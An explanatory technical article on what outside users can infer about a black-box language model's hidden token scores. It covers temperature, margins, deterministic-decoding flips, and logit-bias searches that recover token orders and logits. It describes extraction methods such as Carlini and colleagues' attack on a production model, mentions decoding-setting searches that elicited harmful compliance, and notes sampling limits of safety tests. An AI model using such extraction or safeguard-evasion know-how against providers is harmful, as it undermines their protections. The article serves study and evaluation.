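# What can be recovered from a black-box language model with candidate sets, prompt changes, repeated samples and distillation

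## How a language model chooses its output and what an outside user can see

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text produced so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Decoding software then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

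The company that runs the model can read all of those scores. Someone who uses the model through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests) usually gets only the text. This is called black-box access. The user can send prompts and read outputs but can't see the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) or the activations (the intermediate values it computes while running). The text still carries information about the hidden scores, and users can extract more of it by restricting the answers the model may give, rewording the prompt, asking the same question many times, or training a second model on the outputs. How much these methods can recover depends on the arithmetic that turns scores into text and on which controls the provider makes available.

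### From scores to a chosen token

The raw score of a token is its logit, written z_i for token i. A function named softmax converts logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the results add up to 1. The temperature T is a positive number that divides the logits before the exponential is applied. In ordinary sampling, the software draws the next token at random with these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. Lowering T widens the gaps between the scaled logits and concentrates the draws on the top tokens, and raising it does the opposite. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so by convention that setting means deterministic, or greedy, decoding, in which the software always picks the highest-scoring token.

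Suppose a multiple-choice question has four possible answers, A, B, C and D, each a single token. At temperature 1 the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and every other token a probability too small to matter. Setting A's logit to 0 puts the others at -0.51, -1.20 and -2.30, the natural logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Softmax then runs the other way: the exponentials are 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they add up to 2, and dividing each by 2 returns the original probabilities. The same four logits give quite different probabilities at other temperatures:

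| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the four never changes. Under greedy decoding the user sees A every time, and would also see A every time if the probabilities at temperature 1 were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

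### Why outputs can only fix margins

Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each exponential becomes exp((z_i + c)/T), which is exp(c/T) times its old value, and that factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and every term of the denominator. Logits of 0, -0.51, -1.20 and -2.30 therefore produce the same probabilities as logits of 7, 6.49, 5.80 and 4.70, and a user cannot distinguish the two sets with any number of queries. In statistical terms, the overall level of the logits is not identified, meaning that two models can differ in it and still give identical observations. For a vocabulary of V tokens, outputs can determine at most V - 1 numbers at any one position, which is three in this example.

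Those numbers are the margins, the differences between the logits of two candidates. Dividing one softmax probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

z_i - z_j = T × log(p_i / p_j)

At temperature 1, the margin of A over B is log(0.50/0.30), or 0.51. The sum over the vocabulary cancels in this ratio, so a user can measure A against B without knowing anything about the other hundred thousand tokens.

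The ratio still depends on the temperature T, though. A user who sees A and B in the ratio 50 to 30 without knowing the temperature cannot distinguish a margin of 0.51 at temperature 1 from a margin of 1.02 at temperature 2. The user can recover only the relative sizes of the margins. C lies about 2.4 times as far below A as B does, whatever the temperature. This problem arises with services that neither disclose the temperature nor let the user set it.

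Some services report logprobs, the logarithms of token probabilities. At temperature 1, a token's logprob is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum. That logarithm is the same for every token, so a full list of logprobs is enough to compute the margin between any two tokens' logits. A full list of logits would add only that shared constant, which doesn't affect the model's output.

### What "preference" means for a model

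A model prefers A to B on a given prompt if A has the higher logit. Where a user can measure the difference between the logits, its size is also part of the preference. Calling this a preference doesn't imply that the model wants anything, that A is correct, or that the order would stay the same if the question were worded differently.

For an answer of several tokens the relevant quantity is the probability of the whole string. If x is the prompt and y_1 to y_n are the answer's tokens, then

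P(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × ... × p(y_n | x, y_1, ..., y_(n-1))

and the logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' logprobs. Preferences between whole answers need not agree with preferences between first tokens. Say that the first token is "New" with probability 0.40 and "Boston" with probability 0.38, and that "York" follows "New" with probability 0.90. "New York" then has probability 0.36 as a whole, slightly less than "Boston". Greedy decoding would still return "New York", because it commits to the first token before the second one comes into play.

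A model can word the same answer in several ways. "A", "A." and "The answer is A" are different strings, each with its own probability, and the probability that the model gives answer A in some form is the sum over all such strings. The four-candidate example uses one-token answers to avoid this complication.

### Kinds of access, from least to most informative

The list of outputs among which the model may choose is the candidate set. A user can shrink it through constrained decoding, in which the software blocks, at each step, every token that cannot lead to an allowed output. The user can also tilt it with a logit bias, a number of the user's own choosing that the software adds to a token's logit before decoding. Here is how the main kinds of access look for the four answers, at temperature 1 wherever there is a random draw:

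| What the user gets | Result in the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice only | A | A outscores the other three |
| Top choice from a restricted or biased candidate set | B after blocking A; C after blocking A and B | The full order, and the margins too if the user can vary the bias |
| Random samples | Roughly 50 A, 30 B, 15 C and 5 D in 100 draws | Estimates of all four probabilities, with sampling error |
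| Top few logprobs (here two) | -0.69 for A, -1.20 for B | The margin of 0.51, and the 0.20 of probability left for all other tokens together |
| All logits | Four numbers, up to a constant | Every margin |

The order is loose because it ranks kinds of access only by what the interface returns directly. A user with weaker access can sometimes learn more than a user with stronger access by making more queries. For instance, adding slightly more than 0.51 to B's logit changes the greedy output from A to B, so a user who searches for the point where the output changes can estimate that margin more precisely than they could from a hundred random samples.

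### What OpenAI's interface allows in late 2026

According to its documentation, OpenAI offers everything in the table except the full set of logits. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older of its two main text interfaces, lists a temperature between 0 and 2, with a default of 1, and a logit bias between -100 and 100. A bias near -100 should ban a token, and one near 100 should force it. A single request can return up to 128 samples, though the user pays for the tokens in all of them. The interface can also report logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If the emitted token is not in the top 20, the interface reports -9999 instead of its real logprob. A seed parameter is meant to make sampling repeatable, but OpenAI has deprecated it and does not guarantee determinism even with the same seed and settings.

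The page also warns that support for these parameters differs by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a request to GPT-5.2 may include temperature or logprobs only when reasoning effort is "none", the setting that switches the intermediate text off. The same rule applies to GPT-5.1, but the original GPT-5 models return an error for these parameters at any setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* keeps the rule for the next generation. According to the same guide, however, "none" is unavailable for GPT-6 Astra, the top model in that range, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, so requests to these two models can't include either parameter.

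*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents OpenAI's two newest models, Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates the release to 17 November. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models states that both reject a reasoning effort of "none". If the GPT-6 rule on parameters still applies to them, which seems likely, users can't set the temperature or get logprobs with either model.

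| OpenAI models | Can reasoning be off? | Temperature and logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No | Refused |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Refused |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | Probably refused |

Reports that OpenAI's reasoning models reject temperature and logprobs are therefore correct, as are reports that some GPT-5 versions accept them when reasoning is off. Support for logit bias is less clear. Reasoning models have generally rejected it, but neither guide includes it among the restricted parameters, and the general reference page still lists it, so a developer has to test it on the model in question. Providers limited how users could use logit bias and logprobs in 2024, after researchers combined the two to recover part of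 a commercial model's weights.

Servers can also behave differently from what the documentation permits. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested requests with reasoning off. One found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the logprob of the emitted token. Requesting two or more alternatives per position, which a user needs to do to calculate a margin, caused a server error on all of them except GPT-5.1. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini. These are a few people's quick tests, and the behaviour evidently changed while they were testing.

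One participant in that thread also guessed that the servers accepted the temperature parameter but ignored it. A user can check this by repeating a question at a low and a high temperature. In the running example, if the servers apply the parameter, A should make up about 93 in 100 answers at temperature 0.2 and about 38 in 100 at temperature 2, a difference large enough to detect easily.

Restrictions on the candidate set have remained much more available than the numerical controls. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a user can give GPT-5 a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that defines valid strings, and GPT-5 limits its output to those strings. The grammar applies to custom tools, so the model writes the constrained text as input to a tool the developer has defined. GPT-5.2 kept this feature. A grammar that allows only four one-letter strings defines a candidate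 set in the sense used above. OpenAI notes that GPT-6 also supports Structured Outputs, which makes a response fit a template that the developer supplies. The template can limit a field to the values A, B, C and D. A user of GPT-6 Astra can therefore still remove A from the list and see what the model returns, though not under greedy decoding.

None of these rules binds Anthropic or Google, whose interfaces a user has to check separately.

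### When hidden reasoning comes before the answer

The softmax formula describes one position in the text. If the model answers immediately, the position that matters is the one right after the prompt, and the four logits in the example are all there is to know about the choice. A reasoning model first generates a stretch of intermediate text, and the final letter depends on that text as well as on the question. Writing r for the reasoning text and a for the answer,

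P(a | x) = sum_r P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The probability of an answer is its average probability over every reasoning text the model might produce, weighted by how likely each text is. Nobody can compute this average directly because there are too many possible texts. According to OpenAI, its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

Two models can have the same answer probabilities when averaged over their reasoning texts, even if the individual texts lead to very different probabilities. In the first model, every text leaves A at 0.50, B at 0.30, C at 0.15 and D at 0.05. In the second, each text makes one answer nearly certain, and that answer is A for 50% of texts (weighted by probability), B for 30%, C for 15% and D for 5%. A user who only counts final answers gets the same frequencies from both. A logprob at the answer position would distinguish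 them, because it would show a probability for A of 0.50 in the first model and close to 1 or 0 in the second. But it applies to a single reasoning text, so it doesn't give the average by itself. With the second model, a user could see a probability of 0.99 for A when the overall probability is 0.50.

Greedy decoding also no longer always returns the more probable answer. Suppose that five reasoning texts lead to A, each with probability 0.10, while B's 0.30 comes from one text with probability 0.20 and another with 0.10. Greedy decoding follows a single text. If it follows the one with probability 0.20, the user sees B every time, although A is more probable overall. Changing the temperature no longer has the simple effect shown in the table of temperatures, because it alters the probabilities of every token in the reasoning and so changes which texts the model is likely to produce. One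 can still define the margin between A and B as log(P(A | x) / P(B | x)), and it is still 0.51, but it now combines the probabilities of many reasoning texts and is no longer the difference between two of the model's logits.

OpenAI returns a summary of a model's reasoning on request but never the raw text, and it passes reasoning between calls only in a form the user cannot read. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also drops stored reasoning when the user edits the conversation that came before it. OpenAI describes removals of this kind as one of its safeguards against distillation, the training of a second model on the first one's outputs. A user therefore cannot hold one reasoning text fixed, change a detail of the question and see whether the answer changes.

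With such a model, a user can only sample repeatedly at settings the provider controls, and the hidden text makes each sample expensive. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and Rojas gives the output price per million tokens as $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At 500 reasoning tokens per call, a thousand one-letter answers would cost about $5 from Sol and $20 from Astra, excluding the small charge for the prompt. At 20,000 reasoning tokens per call, they would cost about $200 and $800.

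## What one deterministic answer reveals

The simplest case is a single query, under greedy decoding, to a model that answers immediately. If the model returns token k from a vocabulary of V tokens, the user learns that

z_k ≥ z_j for every other token j

and nothing more. That is V - 1 inequalities, one for each token that lost. The sign is ≥ because two tokens can tie exactly, in which case the software picks one by a rule of its own.

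In the running example, the user learns that A leads, but the other three answers could be in any of six orders, and A's lead could be 0.001 or 10. The inequalities still set loose limits on the probabilities at temperature 1. If the four answers share nearly all of the probability, A must have at least 0.25, and none of the others can have more than 0.5.

If a query has V possible results, its answer conveys at most log2(V) bits. That is 2 bits for four candidates and about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The answer conveys the full amount only if the user considered every result equally likely beforehand. A user who was already 90% sure of A, and divided the rest evenly among B, C and D, gains 0.63 bits on average. Repeating the query adds nothing if decoding is truly deterministic.

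A longer answer conveys more, but the extra information is about later positions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 strings of 20 tokens, so a 20-token answer can convey at most about 312 bits. Each new token adds inequalities that apply only after the text preceding it, so they don't narrow down A's lead at the first position.

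### Two models with the same greedy output

Compare the model in the running example with a second one:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.001 |
| Probability of C | 0.15 | 0.009 |
| Probability of D | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Greedy output | A | A |
| Second choice | B | D |
| Margin of A over the second choice | 0.51 | 3.88 |

The greedy output doesn't show how confident the model is or which answer comes second. It also doesn't show that the model lacks some behaviour. Suppose two models both give A in a greedy test, and B is an answer the developer never wants. Sampled 1,000 times at temperature 1, one model gives B about 300 times and the other about once.

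Testing more prompts may not distinguish two models. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 5 has the same effect on its probabilities as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2. The new model returns the same greedy text as the old one for every prompt, but in the running example A's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.93. Multiplying by 0.1 instead would lower A's probability to 0.28 and raise D's to 0.22. To tell such models apart, the user has to change how the tokens compete, for instance by adding a known bias to one token's logit.

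### The greedy answer and the most probable answer

Suppose a model gives the first token X a probability of 0.6 and Y a probability of 0.4. After X, two endings are equally likely, so each answer that starts with X has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After Y, one ending has a probability of 0.9, which gives that answer a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The most probable whole answer therefore starts with Y. Greedy decoding picks X, can't revise that choice, and returns one of the answers with probability 0.30.

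The "New York" example depended on a narrow gap between two first tokens, but here X is well ahead. A first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that begin with it, so X can lead because it has several fairly likely endings. If ten equally likely endings split X's 0.6, greedy decoding would return an answer with a probability of 0.06, a sixth of the best answer's.

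*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against deterministic inference, blurs this distinction. It defines the greedy output as the most probable whole answer, then adds that in practice the software picks the most probable token at each step. With X and Y, the two methods give different answers.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the endings mean. If the two X answers mean the same thing, their combined probability is 0.60, and greedy decoding has found the better-supported answer. If they contradict each other, the Y answer has more support than either. The user cannot check this from the greedy output, because it contains no information about any position after Y.

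### Why temperature zero often fails to repeat

The same prompt at temperature zero often produces different text from one run to the next, usually because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition affects the result: (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) comes out as 0.1. This example is from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A model's logits come from very long sums, and GPU programs called kernels divide up those sums differently depending on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how busy the server is. Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of a user's logits, and if the top two logits are close enough, it can also change the token.

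The result of a matrix multiplication changes when the batch size does. Repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that results vary because parallel GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order.

Expert routing can amplify a small difference. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router at each layer sends a token through only a few of many subnetworks. If two experts have similar scores, rounding can change which one the router picks, and the logits may then change by much more than the rounding error. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and *Variational Routing* (2026) found that small, meaningless noise changes which experts are picked, more so at some layers than at others. Both papers added the noise on purpose, so their results don't establish how often rounding changes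 the choice of experts on a working server.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open mixture-of-experts model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. Making the arithmetic repeatable evidently made the routing of tokens to experts repeatable too.

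Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that changing the batch size altered between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five smaller open models, depending on the model and the benchmark. They counted only positions where the preceding text was still the same. Such rates add up over a long answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, had a small fine-tuned model answer 256 school maths problems, both alone and in batches of 32, and 53.8% of the answers differed between the two runs. They counted 197 mismatched tokens in about 30,000, or 0.65%. If mismatches are independent, an answer of 119 tokens, the average in their test, has a 54% chance of containing at least one at that rate.

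Hardware and batch size can also change a model's final score. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. On a 500-question benchmark, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

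With commercial services, the main obstacle is often that users can't get greedy decoding. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two routes, five times a day for two days. Eight of the 14 deployments rejected temperature zero. The four Google deployments accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's reasoning models also accept a temperature setting without effect, according to DeepSeek's documentation.

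Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero in Suzuki's test. Within a day, its text varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on 2 through Amazon's. Its verdict on whether a document met a requirement changed on 4 prompts through Anthropic's interface and on none through Amazon's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Several fixes exist, but only whoever runs the server can apply them:

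| Fix | How it works | Reported cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Add numbers in the same order at every batch size | Thinking Machines Lab: a 26-second job took 42 to 55 seconds. Suzuki: 18% more time |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Makes rounding errors far smaller | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty: roughly twice the memory and computation. Yuan and colleagues save memory by storing the weights in 16 bits |
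| Selective checking | Recomputes a token deterministically when the top two logits are close | Chu and colleagues: checks on 15% to 19% of tokens for two models, and on 50% for a third |
| Training for wider margins | Penalises small gaps between the top two logits | Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty: 35% fewer flips, but accuracy 2.9 points lower |

The selective method is a variant of *LLM-42* (2026) that uses less computation. LLM-42 checks every token, according to Chu and colleagues. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving software SGLang adopted the batch-invariant kernels, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives their overhead in SGLang as about 34%.

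### How close a tie does a flip imply?

If rounding moves each logit by at most ε, two tokens can swap ranks only when their logits differ by at most 2ε. A flip at temperature zero is therefore evidence that the two tokens' logits were close, but how close depends on the number format. In a test with FP16, the more precise of the two common 16-bit formats, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 62 flips in 32,640 steps, all where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. A gap of 0.05 corresponds to odds of about 51 to 49 between the two tokens.

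Rounding in BF16 is eight times coarser. In their tests with that format, the median margin at a flip was 0.125 (odds of 53 to 47), but the largest ranged from 0.5 to 0.875 (about 71 to 29), depending on how they had trained the model. On a server where flips happen at margins that large, A and B in the running example, which are 0.51 apart, could occasionally change places even though A is clearly ahead. In a milder case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another.

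The 992-to-8 split in the Feynman test reflects how often the server's batches rounded one way or the other, so the frequency of flips can't be used to estimate the tokens' probabilities. Random sampling from two tokens with nearly equal probabilities would have given close to 500 of each.

The absence of flips is weak evidence of a wide margin. In the FP16 test, 1,343 of the 1,405 steps with a margin below 0.05 didn't flip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that one model's margins stopped changing with batch size when the text was exactly 512 tokens long, apparently by accident. Suzuki calculates that five identical answers rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

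In a long answer, the near-tie is at the first token that differs, and every later token follows from a different text. If a model reasons for 500 tokens and its final answer changes from A to B, the near-tie may have been between "know" and "have" near the start, and the model may strongly favour A after one reasoning text and B after the other. Near-ties don't explain every flip, however. In one reasoning model that Chu and colleagues tested, about 10% of the alternative tokens ranked outside the top 50.

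### How much do greedy tests miss?

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that tests of whether a prompt can break a model's safeguards usually use greedy decoding, and recommends judging several samples instead. Joshi and colleagues claim more broadly that greedy decoding hides a model's fragility, abilities and dangerous outputs.

The study compared greedy decoding, with one answer per question, to a majority vote over ten samples at temperature 0.7. It covered 17 models and four language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and measured the share of each model's original accuracy that remained after the questions were reworded. For Claude, this share was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with voting. Voting preserved more accuracy for almost every model and task.

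I find little here that isolates greedy decoding as the cause.

The comparison is between one answer and ten, so the gain may come from voting rather than from sampling itself. Scoring the ten samples separately and averaging the results would distinguish the two effects. For a one-token label, voting should hardly help. The top token is the most likely draw at any temperature, so a vote over enough samples picks the same token as greedy decoding. A consistent gap must then have another source, such as text the model writes before the label or several wordings of the same label.

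Another weakness is that the measure is a ratio, so a method that does worse on the original questions gets a higher value for the same accuracy on the reworded ones. The models are old, mostly from GPT-4o's generation or earlier, and the list includes a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, a size that Meta did not release. Joshi and colleagues direct much of their criticism at batch-invariant kernels, but a server can use those kernels and still sample at any temperature.

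The claim about dangerous outputs is stronger because part of it is simple arithmetic. B has a probability of 0.30 under Model 1, but a greedy test never shows it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also cites experimental support from 2023, when researchers got models to comply with harmful requests just by searching over decoding settings. The paper argues that even the hundreds of samples per prompt used in some safety tests are probably too few. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, 300 samples have only a 3% chance of catching it.

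Suzuki's results show that a single answer also misses a lot in current models. Over five runs in one day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of 70 prompts and changed the passages it cited as evidence on 23. But the model does not accept a temperature of zero, so these runs compare one random sample with several. They do not show how much a greedy run would have missed.

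## Blocking or biasing single tokens to recover their order and margins

A greedy answer shows only which candidate comes first. To find the second, a user can block the first and ask again. In the running example, the first query returns A, the same prompt with A blocked returns B, and with A and B blocked it returns C. D must be last, so three queries give the order of all four. In general, ordering k candidates takes k - 1 queries.

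No other series of blocks could recover the order in fewer queries. If C ranks directly below B, the user can learn that B outranks C only from a query that returns B while C is still allowed. Each query returns only one candidate, so every candidate except the lowest-ranked needs its own query.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, a user got "Whispers of the Engine Guru" from a model, blocked "Engine", and got "Whispers of the Wrench Wizard". The user had to block two tokens, because "Engine" with a space in front of it is a different token from "Engine" without one. If decoding was greedy, the first token of "Wrench" was the model's second choice at that position. The change from "Guru" to "Wizard" doesn't show how the model ranks those two words, because each followed different text.

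Under greedy decoding, blocking reveals only the order of the tokens. A model that gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.97, 0.02, 0.009 and 0.001 returns A when nothing is blocked, B when A is blocked, and C when A and B are both blocked. Any change to the logits that preserves their order leaves these answers unchanged, so blocking cannot measure the margins.

### Finding a margin with a bias

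Blocking is the extreme case of a negative logit bias. A smaller bias changes the contest between tokens by a known amount, and that is enough to measure a margin. If the user adds b to the logit of token i and leaves the others alone, token i wins when

z_i + b > z_top

where z_top is the highest of the other logits. The smallest bias that makes token i win is therefore z_top - z_i, which is the margin itself.

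The user can find this value by binary search. They try the middle of the range of possible values, keep the half that fits the answer, and repeat. Each query halves the range, so narrowing a range R down to a precision δ takes about log2(R/δ) queries. Suppose the user knows that B is at most 10 below A and wants the margin to within 0.01. Since log2(10/0.01) is 9.97, this takes ten queries:

| Query | Bias on B | Answer | The margin lies between |
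|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | B | 0 and 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | B | 0 and 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | B | 0 and 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.625 | B | 0 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.3125 | A | 0.3125 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.4688 | A | 0.4688 and 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.5469 | B | 0.4688 and 0.5469 |
| 8 | 0.5078 | A | 0.5078 and 0.5469 |
| 9 | 0.5273 | B | 0.5078 and 0.5273 |
| 10 | 0.5176 | B | 0.5078 and 0.5176 |

The midpoint of the last interval is 0.513, and the true margin is 0.511. Measuring the margins for C and D takes ten more queries each, for a total of 30. Applying softmax to the three margins then gives probabilities accurate to within 0.2 percentage points, provided that tokens outside the four have negligible probability. Random sampling would need about 62,500 draws to estimate A's probability with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

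Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, used this search as part of a method for reconstructing hidden prompts from a model's next-token probabilities. Their version doesn't need a range in advance, because it starts with a tiny bias, doubles it until the token wins, and then searches below that value. Starting from 0.01, it would take seven queries to reach a winning bias for B (0.64) and six more to narrow it down. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, searched a fixed range, then looked for ways to use fewer queries.

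A single query can test whether A is at least three times as probable as B, by adding 1.10, the logarithm of 3, to B's logit. In the running example B then wins, so A is less than three times as probable. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to check and correct a classifier's probabilities over a set of labelled examples. It makes at most one query per example and does not need to recover any example's exact probability.

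### What rounding does to the search

A binary search approaches the bias at which two tokens tie, and rounding can change the answer near a tie. In the BF16 tests by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, half of the flips happened at margins of 0.125 or more. Six of the ten queries in the table put B within 0.125 of a tie with A.

One wrong answer causes only a limited error, however. If the server wrongly returns A at query 4, the user concludes that the margin is above 0.625, and the later queries converge on 0.625. The error is 0.11, the gap between the two tokens when rounding flipped their order. On a server where flips happen at gaps of up to 0.125, the measured margin is therefore accurate to about 0.125, and halving the interval further doesn't improve it.

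In exact arithmetic, queries can recover the margins between logits but not their overall level, no matter how many are made. Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding can reveal this level on a server whose arithmetic repeats exactly. Their method uses the spacing between the numbers a computer can store. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers are 2^-19 apart just below 32 and 2^-18 apart just above it.

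Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. The user adds 2 to the first and 4 + 3 × 2^-21 to the second, so the second should win by 3 × 2^-21. But floating-point numbers just above 32 are spaced too widely to represent that difference, so the second sum rounds down to 32. The two tokens tie, and the first wins if the server breaks ties in its favour. If both logits are lower by 0.125, the margin between them is still 2, but the sums fall below 32, where the spacing is fine enough to keep them apart, and the second token wins.

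With at most 52 queries of this kind, Chen and Gong can recover both original logits exactly. They ran an extended version on three widely used serving programs with a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, and it succeeded on all 128 inputs in each. The method requires greedy decoding, 32-bit addition and logits that stay identical from one query to the next, which rules out a busy server whose logits shift with the batch size. The user also learns nothing more about the model's preferences from the recovered constant. A provider can prevent recovery of the constant by subtracting the highest logit from every logit before adding any bias.

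Chen and Gong also point out that some servers rescale or clip the logits before adding the bias. Any search of this kind then measures the processed values, not the model's own logits.

### Searching for many margins at once

Each query in the one-token search has two possible results, A or B, so it gives at most one bit. A query that biases several tokens has more possible results. Suppose the user knows only that B, C and D each lie between 0 and 10 below A, and adds 5 to all three. The biased logits are 0 for A, 4.49 for B, 3.80 for C and 2.70 for D, so B wins. The user learns from that one answer that B's margin is at most 5 and that B outscores both C and D.

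In general, if token k wins when the biases are b, then

z_j - z_k ≤ b_k - b_j for every other token j

Each answer adds one inequality for every token that was not returned, and inequalities from different queries can be combined. Suppose earlier answers show that B is at most 0.6 below A and C is at most 0.8 below B. Then C is at most 1.4 below A, even if the user has never compared C with A directly.

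Several chains of inequalities may connect the same two tokens, and the chain with the smallest total gives the tightest limit. Finding it is a shortest-path problem on a graph where each token is a node and each inequality is an edge whose length is the limit it sets. Some lengths can be negative, but no loop can have a negative total, because the true logits satisfy every inequality. After each answer, Carlini and colleagues update the limits on all the margins with a standard shortest-path algorithm, which takes on the order of N^3 steps for N tokens but no extra queries.

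The choice of biases also affects how much each answer reveals. If the margins of B, C and D are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a bias of 5 on each lets A win only when all three margins exceed 5, which has a probability of 1 in 8. With 300 biased tokens, the probability would be 1 in 2^300, so A would almost never win and the user would rarely learn that a margin is larger than some value. A bias of 3.7 works better for three tokens. Each margin exceeds 3.7 with probability 0.63, and 0.63^3 is 0.25, so all four tokens have an equal chance of winning and the answer conveys two bits. The best method without logprobs in Carlini and colleagues' paper uses biases chosen to give every token an equal chance of winning.

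They measured how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones:

| Method | Logprobs needed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many tokens, biases at the middle of each range | None | 5.4 | 15.7 |
| Many tokens, roughly equal chances of winning | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |
| Four tokens compared with the top token | Top five | 0.25 | 23.0 |

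The method in the last row needs no search. A large bias b lifts a token into the list of reported logprobs, and the user reads the margin off the difference. If y_R is the reported logprob of the top token and y_i is that of the biased token, then

z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + b

Adding 5 to D's logit in the running example changes the reported logprobs to -2.82 for A and -0.12 for D. Subtracting D's logprob from A's gives -2.70, and adding back the 5 gives D's margin of 2.30. With five logprobs in the list, one request yields four margins. Carlini and colleagues also designed a method that extracts five logits from the same list, but it did worse in practice, at 0.64 queries per logit and 11.5 bits, because it magnifies rounding errors.

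### How few queries could be enough?

Carlini and colleagues also worked out a lower limit for any method that sees only the winning token. Suppose there are l logits, each equally likely to be anywhere in a range R and independent of the rest. At a precision of δ, a logit has R/δ distinguishable values, so specifying it takes log2(R/δ) bits, and specifying all of them takes l × log2(R/δ). The answer to a query is one of l tokens, so it conveys at most log2(l) bits. The user therefore needs at least

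l × log2(R/δ) / log2(l)

queries. The same reasoning applies to the running example, which has three unknown margins and four possible answers. The margins contain 3 × 9.97 bits and each answer conveys at most 2, so the minimum is 15 queries, half of what three separate binary searches take.

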